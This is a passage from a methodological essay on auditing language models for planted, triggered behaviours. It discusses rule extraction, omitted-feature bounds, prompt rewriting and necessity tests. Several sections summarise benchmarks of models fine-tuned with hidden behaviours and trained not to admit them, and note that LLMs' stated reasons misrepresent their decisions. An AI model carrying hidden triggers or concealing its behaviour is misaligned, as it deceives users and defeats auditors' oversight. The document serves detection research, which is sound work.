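| Top-ranked rule | Exact match? | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Commonality at most 2, positivity at least 3 | Yes | 1 |
| The same, plus interdisciplinarity at least 2 | No | 0.87 |
| Commonality at most 2, positivity at least 4 | No | 0.78 |
| Commonality at most 2 | No | 0.69 |

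A method that always missed one threshold by a single level would get an MRR of 0 and an MCC of 0.78. Sovrano reports only exact matches, so we can't tell from his results how many failures were near misses. He does note that the rules extracted for GPT-3.5 Turbo closely matched the planted ones but had incorrect conditions.

The best measure depends on what the rule is for. A near miss may be good enough for an auditor who wants a list of topics to check by hand. Someone who wants to know what controls the behaviour needs more than a high MCC, because the last rule in the table gets 0.69 but leaves out positivity.

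A single rule made of thresholds can only select neighbouring levels, so it can't exactly match the trigger with gaps, which selects interdisciplinarity 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 and 4. If the levels are equally common, a rule that selects just one of the three has an MCC of 0.41. Sovrano also treats low negativity as equivalent to high positivity, and a rule about negativity would select slightly different topics.

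*Searching for What Matters* (2026) argues that neither kind of matching to a fixed answer is enough. A proposed rule can be valid without being the planted one, or it can name the right variables but get the conditions, direction or size of the effect wrong. The paper's benchmark, OpenHypBench, contains 351 planted mechanisms in tables with 53 to 65 visible features. Because these mechanisms generate the data, one can work out what would happen if a feature changed and check each claim against the result. Sovrano's setup would allow a similar test, in which one changes a stored commonality rating from 2 to 3, runs the program again, and sees whether the response changes as the rule predicts.

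### Why the input scores could not fail

The program that triggered the planted behaviours used the same stored ratings that RuleSHAP later searched. The input scores therefore contained everything relevant to the planted triggers, though Sovrano doesn't discuss this. As a result, the benchmark tests rule extraction and output scoring much more than input abstraction.

Suppose someone replaced each topic's commonality rating with a random number from 1 to 5. The program would request long answers whenever the number was 5, and RuleSHAP would search a column containing the same numbers. RuleSHAP could find the rule just as easily, and perhaps more easily, because a random column wouldn't correlate with the other features. It could therefore do well on this benchmark even if the input scores had nothing to do with the topics.

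Sovrano presents the design as a strength because the evaluation doesn't depend on whether the model hallucinates its ratings or on how the scoring prompts are worded. That is reasonable for comparing RuleSHAP with RuleFit, since rating errors would otherwise hide which method was better. But an auditor of a real model has to worry about those errors, and about triggers that no feature measures.

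The output side was a more realistic test. The models wrote real text, which the scorers could misjudge, and the results suggest they sometimes did. RuleSHAP found 20 of 30 rules (67%) for length, subjectivity and the Gunning–Fog index, but 20 of 40 (50%) for the three LLM ratings. RuleFit found 13 and 9 respectively. Noise in the ratings may explain the lower rates for the LLM ratings. Another possible reason is that the instructions never mentioned oversimplification or overload. Sovrano expected one-sentence answers to be oversimplified, but one sentence may be enough for a simple topic.

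The planted effects were also unusually large, and a jump from one sentence to three long paragraphs is much easier to detect than a slight change of tone. MRR measures only whether the planted rule ranks highly. RuleSHAP kept hundreds of other rules for each model, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of them were false.

### Certificates did not predict success

A stronger correlation certificate (a higher distance correlation between input and output scores) should go with better recovery if it indicates a more trustworthy explanation. The comparison is simple in the univariate template because commonality alone controls the length.

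| Model | Certificate for commonality and length | SHAP's rank for commonality | Rules found by RuleSHAP | Rules found by RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87 | 1st | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.46 | 4th | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 1st | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 2nd | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 7th | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

RuleSHAP did not consistently do better on models with stronger certificates. GPT-4o had only the third-strongest certificate but was the only model for which RuleSHAP found every rule. Llama 3.1 8B had the weakest, yet RuleSHAP did as well on it as on GPT-4o mini, which had the strongest. The comparison is rough because each model has only three rules, two of which concern LLM ratings instead of length. Still, it gives no reason to use certificate size to decide how far to trust a rule.

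The ranks for SHAP are calculated from the reciprocal ranks that Sovrano reports. For Llama 3.1 8B, SHAP ranked six other features above the only one that controlled the behaviour. The cause may be whatever weakened this model's certificate, or SHAP's reliance on substitute topics. RuleSHAP still found two of the three rules, so it can find rules even when the attributions are poor.

### Rules from models with nothing planted

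Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the models' ordinary explanations of more than 30,000 topics and looked at the five highest-ranked rules for each output score. All five models wrote more positively about topics they had rated as positive and more negatively about those they had rated as negative. Both GPT-4o models wrote longer explanations of technical or conceptually dense topics. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 used simpler prose for common topics.

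These relations are much weaker than the planted ones. The correlation between a topic's positivity and the sentiment of the response was at most 0.3, which would account for about 9% of the variance if the relation were linear. The correlation between commonality and the Gunning–Fog index was about −0.22, which would account for about 5%. Some rules linked interdisciplinary topics to harder prose, but the correlation was only about 0.05, and Sovrano suspects that these rules are spurious.

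Sovrano's examples show that such a rule can reveal little about a single response. According to one rule, GPT-4o is less subjective about technical topics. Yet its explanation of "Pathological Mechanisms in Neurovascular Coupling" (technical complexity 5/5) scored 0.59 for subjectivity, while its explanation of "Charity Shop Purchases" (1/5) scored 0. One pair can't refute a tendency across thousands of topics. But the words Sovrano highlights as subjective in the medical explanation include "inadequate" and "crucial", which are ordinary in a description of blood supply to the brain, so the score may partly reflect medical vocabulary rather than slant.

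Without a planted rule to compare with, researchers can still check whether a finding holds on new topics. Sovrano did this only for Llama 3.1 8B, by testing direction consistency, which is whether an effect keeps its sign on topics that weren't used to find the rule. This guards against rules that fit chance patterns, but it is a weak test. A rule that predicts 500 extra characters would pass if the real difference on new topics were five. A rule that names the wrong feature would also pass if that feature were correlated with the right one in the new topics as it was in the old ones.

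Sovrano suggests using such rules to correct a model, for example by fine-tuning, but leaves this to future work. Another option would be to steer the model only when a topic meets a rule's conditions. If an intervention moves the targeted score in the intended direction, the rule has some practical use, but this doesn't show that the rule describes why the model behaved as it did. In the crime example, an instruction to use neutral language for topics with low positivity would soften many of the negative responses, even though low positivity doesn't cause them. A useful control would apply the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen topics. If the rule adds anything, intervening on the topics it selects should remove more of the unwanted behaviour than intervening on the random ones.

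Steering could also change scores it doesn't target, since the output scores overlap. For example, shortening a response will probably lower its rating for information overload but may raise its rating for oversimplification. An auditor who reports only the targeted score could therefore describe a harmful change as an improvement.

### A harder test

The benchmark would be more realistic if people decided which topics meet Sovrano's triggers, while the explanation method still used the LLM's ratings. Suppose that half the topics trigger a behaviour and that the LLM's ratings put 85% of the topics on the correct side of the threshold, with equally many errors in each direction. Even the correct rule would then have an MCC of only 0.70. The gap between 0.70 and 1 would measure the information lost in the input scores. In the original design, this loss is always zero.

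A still harder test would use a trigger that no feature names. For example, a model might give much longer answers when the prompt mentions a child's age. The test could run as follows:

1. Decide which prompts meet the trigger by reading or searching the text, without using any of the scorers.
2. Plant the behaviour and confirm that it appears when it should.
3. Include near misses, such as prompts that mention a child but no age.
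4. Include an unaltered copy of the model.
5. Give both models to auditors who don't know the trigger, and let them choose features, score the texts and extract rules.
6. Check whether their rules predict the behaviour on new prompts, and count the false alarms on the unaltered copy.

An auditor who never identifies the trigger might still earn partial credit for noticing that something is missing. Suppose 5% of prompts meet the trigger, regardless of topic, and each gets a response 1,000 characters longer. The trigger then adds 1,000² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47,500 to the variance in length. If everything else produces a standard deviation of 500 characters, the trigger accounts for 16% of the total variance. An auditor could find this by splitting the variance and seeing how much the topic scores leave unexplained.

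Several recent benchmarks contain parts of such a test, though they were built for other methods. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, including a control with no planted behaviour. One of the other versions formats its answers like a command-line session when the prompt contains a personal aside in parentheses. Sovrano's features would miss this behaviour, because the eleven input scores describe the topic, which the aside doesn't change, and none of the seven output scores measures format. The behaviour would never appear if every prompt just asked the model to explain a topic.

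The closest match to the harder test is probably *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Its planted behaviours depend on the meaning of the prompt, and its training data include as many near misses as real triggers. In one model, the behaviour appears only if the user asks about policy and claims to hold a federal position. The method recovered both conditions without knowing either in advance. Another model becomes more likely to produce sexist content as the user's prompt becomes more racist. An ordinal score could represent this graded trigger well if somebody thought to include it. But the method uses the model's internal activations, which an auditor with only black-box access can't see.

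In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested investigators who don't know what they are looking for. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, while others, such as loyalty to a particular country, may appear only in certain contexts. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses in its own words, and a second LLM judged whether any of them was right. Allowing ten guesses is more lenient than MRR@1, which considers only the first answer, but the agent had no list of features to choose from.

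With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which had another LLM write varied inputs for the model, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Transcripts from Petri lowered the overall rate to 30.9%, but they helped with some behaviours. With the transcripts, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the fairly narrow range of situations in Petri's default scenarios. A table of scores has the same weakness, since no explanation method can find a behaviour that none of the table's prompts triggers.

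An auditor may not need to know the trigger to bring out a hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in controlled settings, fine-tuning a model on a small, fixed set of prompts and completions can reveal hidden behaviours without a resource-intensive search over prompts. The paper adds that the method still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

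It may also be much easier to discover what a model does than when it does it. The method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) reliably identified planted behaviours but struggled to recover their triggers, which were three-digit codes. One possible reason, which the paper calls partly speculative, is that finding a behaviour is like listing a computer function's possible outputs, while finding its trigger is like working out which input produces a particular output. The paper also notes that search methods have had some success with triggers. If this explanation is right, it matters for rule extraction, because a rule's conditions describe the trigger.

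Two other benchmarks build known answers into the texts themselves. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds collections of US congressional bill summaries that differ in known ways, for example in how many concern mental health, and tests whether a method can find the differences. Some differences are rare, and others reverse direction between groups of texts, so they would cancel out in an overall average. *LIBERTy* (2026) generates texts from a fully specified causal model. Changing one concept in that model produces a matching text, so the concept's effect on an LLM's prediction is known, and explanations can be checked against it. This tests whether a named concept affects the LLM's prediction, but not whether an auditor would have thought of the concept.

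*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) addresses that last problem by having an LLM propose the concepts and then testing them on altered inputs. Across seven models and three decision tasks, its black-box pipeline rediscovered gender and race biases in hiring that earlier researchers had found by hand, and it reported new ones, including effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing. Rediscovering known biases is a weaker test than recovering planted ones, because nobody has a complete list of the biases the pipeline should have found.

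## Checking a finding against the original text

A rule that holds on new topics can still get the direction of an effect wrong, because a feature missing from the table can reverse the apparent effect of one that is in it. An auditor can calculate how strong the missing feature would have to be to cause this reversal. Where possible, a better test is to change the original prompts and see how the responses change.

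### How an omitted feature reverses an effect

Consider again the model that writes 200 words by default, adds 200 if the topic is common and adds 400 if the prompt asks for advice. The auditor has still scored only commonality, but people now ask for advice mostly about uncommon topics. Of the prompts about uncommon topics, 90% ask for advice, compared with 10% of those about common topics. In hundreds of words, the average lengths are:

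uncommon topics: 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6

common topics: 2 + 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4

Responses about common topics are therefore 120 words shorter on average, although commonality really makes a response 200 words longer. In general,

observed difference = true effect + effect of the omitted feature × difference in how often it occurs

which here is 2 + 4 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −1.2. The sign flips once requests for advice are more than 50 percentage points commoner among uncommon topics than among common ones.

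Collecting more prompts with the same mix would not reveal the mistake, and neither would checking the ceiling on R². If half the prompts are about common topics, the ceiling is 0.20, the same as when requests for advice were spread evenly and the estimated effect of commonality was correct.

Scoring whether each prompt asks for advice would correct the error, because responses about common topics are 200 words longer both when the prompt asks for advice and when it doesn't.

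### How strong the missing feature would have to be

An auditor can't score a feature that nobody has thought of, but can put a limit on how much it could distort a finding. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) derives such a limit for studies of how one property of a text affects an outcome, such as how factual errors affect readers' beliefs. The rest of the text affects readers too, but no analyst can describe all of it, so these studies use a partial description. In an audit, the text would be the prompt, the property might be a commonality above 3, the description would be the other input scores, and the outcome would be an output score.

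The limit depends on two quantities that the analyst can estimate from the data. The *fidelity* term, σ², is the average squared error when one predicts the outcome from the property and the description. The *overlap* term, ν², measures how far texts with similar descriptions differ in whether they have the property. It is the average of γ², where

γ = 1/p for a text that has the property

γ = −1/(1 − p) for a text that lacks it

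and p is the probability that a text with this description has the property. Despite their names, smaller is better for both terms. If p is always 0.5, ν is 2, the lowest possible value. If the description predicts the property so well that p is always 0.1 or 0.9, ν rises to 3.3, because the estimate then leans heavily on the few texts that go against the pattern.

Two *sensitivity parameters* describe what is missing, and the analyst has to assume values for them. C_Y² is the share of the remaining prediction error that the omitted features would explain. C_D² is the proportion by which ν² would rise if the description included them, which is large when they are closely related to the property. The limit is

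error in the estimated effect ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Suppose that a property seems to raise an output score by 0.30, with σ = 0.5 and ν = 2.4. The *robustness value* is the estimated effect, ignoring its sign, divided by σν:

0.30 / (0.5 × 2.4) = 0.25

The effect keeps its sign as long as C_Y × C_D stays below 0.25. If the omitted features would explain 16% of the remaining error (C_Y = 0.4) and raise ν² by a quarter (C_D = 0.5), the product is 0.20. Sampling error aside, the true effect then lies between 0.06 and 0.54. If they would explain 36% of the error instead (C_Y = 0.6), the product is 0.30 and the range is −0.06 to 0.66, so the auditor can't be sure whether the effect is positive or negative.

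In the advice example, the error is as large as the limit allows. With commonality as the only score, σ is 1.2 and ν is 2, so the observed effect of −1.2 has a robustness value of 0.5. That is twice the value in the previous example, yet the observed effect has the wrong sign. Requests for advice would explain all of the remaining error (C_Y = 1) and raise ν² from 4 to 11.1 (C_D = 1.33). The largest possible error is therefore 1.2 × 2 × 1 × 1.33 = 3.2, so the true effect could be anywhere from −4.4 to 2.0, and it is actually 2.0. A high robustness value means that only strong omitted features could overturn the finding, but such features may still exist.

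An auditor can choose realistic values for C_Y and C_D by dropping a known feature and measuring the effect. With Sovrano's list, for example, the auditor could leave out positivity, refit the models and calculate both parameters. It would be somewhat reassuring if only a feature much stronger than positivity could reverse the finding. But an unscored feature can be stronger than any scored one, as requests for advice were.

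### Tests on reviews and weight-loss posts

Lin and colleagues first tested their approach on Amazon reviews with artificial outcomes, so they knew the true effects. They generated each review's number of "helpful" votes from ten word categories in a standard lexicon, plus noise. They then estimated the effect of one category at a time, using two to nine of the others to describe the rest of the review.

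Adding categories generally brought the estimates closer to the truth. Overlap got worse, but prediction errors fell enough to outweigh this, and the robustness value rose. But when the votes depended on the categories nonlinearly, the robustness value for internet slang stayed about the same up to six categories and then fell sharply. The estimate also began to move away from the truth, although its margin of error still included the true value. With all the other categories in the description, a model could predict very well whether a review contained slang, which left few comparable reviews with and without it.

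The second test used about 5,000 Reddit posts by people taking semaglutide or tirzepatide, two weight-loss drugs. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and the benchmark was a clinical trial of the two drugs. Lin and colleagues described the posts in several ways, including with word lexicons, embeddings and seven attributes that GPT-3.5 extracted.

Nearly all the estimates had the right sign, but every 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. Given that uncertainty, the short descriptions did fairly well. SenteCon-Empath, which uses a language model to score a text on named categories, gave the estimate closest to the trial's result. This method and the seven attributes also had the highest robustness values. Compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers each improved their overlap and brought their estimates within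 the trial's margin of error.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a short list of readable scores, but the evidence is weak. A small embedding called MiniLM came second, and some short descriptions had a negative estimate for ν², even though ν² is an average of squares and can't be negative. Lin and colleagues suspect estimation noise.

They also measured how much leaving information out of the SenteCon-Empath description mattered. Dropping categories such as exercise or healing moved the lower limit of the effect towards zero without reaching it. The limit stayed above zero even when they hid the drug names, body weights and words such as "loss" in the posts. But this limit accounts only for omitted information. The confidence interval, which accounts for chance, included zero, so an effect can be robust to omissions and still be too uncertain to rely on.

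Lin and colleagues' work concerns outcomes such as readers' responses, so using the bound to explain an LLM extends it. One of their main assumptions is that nothing outside the text affects both the property and the outcome, which is reasonable when researchers assign texts to readers at random. The assumption also holds for an LLM if the auditor counts any system instructions and earlier messages as part of the text, because the response depends only on what the model receives and on chance. The method also requires a yes-or-no property, so a rating from 1 to 5 needs a cut-off. Finally, it assumes that the property has been scored correctly, and scoring errors would add a further bias that the bound doesn't cover.

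### Rewriting the prompt

An auditor who can still query the model doesn't have to guess how strong an omitted feature might be. Rewriting a prompt keeps most of its features the same, whether or not anyone has scored them:

1. Take a real prompt and rewrite it to change one feature.
2. Score both versions on every input feature, to check that the intended score moved and to see what else did.
3. Send both versions to the audited model, several times each.
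4. Score the responses and take the difference. Repeat this for many prompts and average the differences.

Here are three versions of one prompt, with the lengths that the model in the advice example would produce:

| Prompt | Asks for advice | Emotional tone | Commonality | Words in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain insomnia. | No | 1/5 | 5/5 | 400 |
| What should I do about insomnia? | Yes | 1/5 | 5/5 | 800 |
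| I'm desperate. What should I do about insomnia? | Yes | 4/5 | 5/5 | 800 |

The first two versions differ in only one score, so comparing them is a fair test of asking for advice. The first and third also differ in tone, so comparing only those two can't show which change made the response longer. Rescoring the versions reveals such side effects only if the changed feature is one of those scored, so reading a sample of the pairs also helps.

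Some features, such as how common insomnia is, belong to the topic and can't be changed by rewording the prompt. Adding "a rare condition" to "Explain insomnia" would test how the model responds to that statement, not how what it has already learned about the topic affects its answers. The auditor can at least use the same wording for every topic. In the advice example, "Explain" followed by the topic gives 400 words for common topics and 200 for uncommon ones, which is the true effect. This works because the omitted feature was in the wording, and the comparison would still be misleading if that feature had belonged to the topics.

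People can do the rewriting, as they did for *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote each review as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and everything else had stayed the same. An edit could make the aspect positive or negative, or remove any mention of it. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating dropped from four stars to two. Five workers checked each edit and five rated each full text. The finished benchmark has 15,089 texts, 12,790 of them edited.

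For each pair, the effect of the edit on a model is the model's output for one version minus its output for the other. Abraham and colleagues used these differences to test explanation methods that try to predict the effect without seeing the edited text. Most of the methods couldn't beat a simple baseline. It found another real review with the same aspect labels as the edited one and used the model's output for that review instead.

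This baseline resembles Sovrano's use of the nearest topic in the table. The result somewhat supports looking up a similar case over using a more elaborate method, but it doesn't show that the lookup is accurate. Restaurant reviews also suit this method. Four aspects with three labels each give only 81 combinations, so exact matches are easy to find, and the four aspects probably cover most of what determines a restaurant's rating. Sovrano's eleven scores have far more combinations and may cover much less of what determines a response.

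### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

An LLM can rewrite texts far more cheaply than people can, but it tends to change more than it was told to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was supposed to change. They were studying reward models, which developers use to score responses when training LLMs. If a reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, correcting them can raise the score even when the intended change has no effect.

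Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The first rewrite changes the feature, and the second changes it back. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original. For a text that starts out with the feature,

effect = score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

and for a text that starts out without it, the subtraction goes the other way. Both rewrites have had their typos corrected, so the correction cancels out.

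One example is a film review full of typos. The feature is whether the text starts with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.

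Reber and colleagues tested this on a large scale by adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of reviews that did and didn't start with a vowel both became less accurate, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also measured how length affected a sentiment classifier, which should respond only to sentiment. They varied how often long reviews were positive while keeping the number of reviews at 9,374. The plain comparison changed a great deal with the correlation between length and sentiment. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the correlation grew.

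The correction also changed conclusions about real reward models. Plain comparisons gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long responses may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60, so price is unlikely to be an obstacle.

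They prove that the method is right on average under two main assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that these changes add to or subtract from the score separately, without altering the effect of the feature itself. An auditor who rewrites prompts instead of responses needs the same assumptions, and either could fail:

- Suppose that an LLM adds 20 words whenever it makes a prompt more anxious and removes 20 whenever it makes one calmer. The anxious version is then always longer, and rewriting twice doesn't remove the difference. Scoring both rewrites for length would reveal the problem.
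- Suppose that the audited model gives a gentler answer only when an anxious message also contains typos. Both rewrites are free of typos, so the measured effect of anxiety is zero, although it is real for many actual users.

A feature's effect can also depend on the starting text. Making calm prompts anxious may have a different effect from making anxious prompts calm, because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the effect separately for texts that originally have the feature and texts that don't.

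### Testing whether a feature is necessary or sufficient

"If the prompt asks for advice, the response is long" could mean that asking for advice is enough to make the response long, or that the response would have been shorter without the request. Testing these two claims requires different edits to the prompt. Suppose a model writes a long response if the topic is common or if the prompt asks for advice. When a prompt has both features, removing either one still leaves the response long, so each feature is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the model wrote long responses only when both features were present, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone.

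Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *Necessary or Sufficient?* to check the reasons that LLMs give for their decisions. They built two tasks, each with 100 synthetic cases. In one, the LLM read a client profile with 18 features, such as age and financial goals, and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, each from a different category, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice. After each decision, the LLM named the three features that had influenced it most, in order.

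The researchers then edited the inputs and ran each edited version three times:

- The *necessity score* of a feature is the share of runs in which the decision changes when only that feature changes.
- The *sufficiency score* is the share of runs in which the decision stays the same when that feature remains and the edit removes or masks the other changeable ones.

They tested eight model configurations, four of which were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others were three Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The averages were:

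| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed feature is more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature is more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated reasons contain some information, but they don't reliably show what matters most. For risk ratings, jailbreak attempts appeared most often in the LLMs' stated reasons, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the ratings more by both measures.

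The percentages for choosing an advisor probably make the reasons look worse than they are. There were 15 unnamed features, and with only three runs per feature, one of them could easily score high by luck. A prompt had at most one unnamed risk, which partly explains the lower figures in that column. The difference across whole sets was small, with an average necessity of 0.584 for the three named features and 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed ones.

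An auditor can apply the same two tests to a rule that came from a table of scores. For the rule "if a topic is uncommon and positive, the response is long", the auditor would check that responses get shorter when either condition fails, and that they stay long when both conditions hold and other features vary. The auditor can also rerun the unedited prompt to measure how often the decision changes by chance. If it changes in 10% of reruns, a feature with no effect would have a necessity score of about 0.1.

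The size of an edit also affects the result. In a separate comparison using Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Pawar and colleagues replaced the risky passage that the LLM had named first. The risk rating changed in 70.6% of runs when the replacement came from a contrasting category, and in 31.1% when it came from the same category. Results were nearly the same for the second and third named passages. Much of the 31.1% may reflect sensitivity to wording, since even a one-point change in the rating counted. The method of removing a feature mattered less. For the first-named feature of a client profile, substituting a very different value gave a necessity of 0.615, and substituting "unknown" gave 0.531.

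### One change in a score, many possible edits

Necessity depends on the edit because many different edits can move a score from 0.2 to 0.8, and the model may respond differently to each.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain the problem with a simplified medical example. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A treatment can bring someone's total to a medium level in two ways:

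| LDL | HDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Medium | 0.8 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.1 |

The question "What happens if we set total cholesterol to medium?" therefore has no single answer. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal this. A trial of a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL would find a low risk of heart disease, but the results wouldn't show that another drug could produce the same total and have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines call setting total cholesterol in this way an *ambiguous manipulation*.

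Scores for a text are like total cholesterol in this respect, since each one summarizes many details. Recall the imaginary model that writes with a polarity of −0.8 about any topic that names a crime and 0.5 about everything else. An auditor who believes that positivity controls the tone could test this by replacing "Child marriage", which has a positivity of 0.2, with a more positive topic:

| New topic | Positivity | Names a crime | Polarity of the response |
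|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that ended child marriage | 0.8 | Yes | −0.8 |
| Getting married in your thirties | 0.8 | No | 0.5 |

Both edits raise positivity by the same amount, but the first has no effect on the response and the second raises its polarity by 1.3. An auditor who tried only the second would conclude that the rule about positivity was correct. With equal numbers of each kind of edit, the average effect would be 0.65, which is wrong for both.

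The ambiguity is harmless if every edit that produces the required scores has the same effect. Spirtes and Scheines give a version of their example in which the chance of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol level. The effect on heart disease is then clear, but the effect on another disease that depends only on HDL still isn't. Similarly, every edit that produces a given positivity score might have the same effect on a response's length but different effects on its tone, so an auditor has to check each output score separately.

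A more specific instruction narrows the range of edits. Reber and colleagues point out that "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" leaves the meaning of "helpful" open, and that also asking for additional relevant information makes the instruction more precise. The added request also changes what the test measures, because a response can be more helpful without being more informative. A report of the finding should therefore state both the feature and the instruction. Reber and colleagues note that some ambiguity is unavoidable in any study of cause and effect.

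Varying the edits also helps. An auditor could ask an LLM for ten ways to make each topic more positive, keep those that leave the other scores unchanged, and look at the spread of the responses as well as their average. In the crime example, some edits would leave the polarity at −0.8 and others would raise it to 0.5. Comparing the two groups would show that the edits raised the polarity only when they removed the crime, which is the feature missing from the table.
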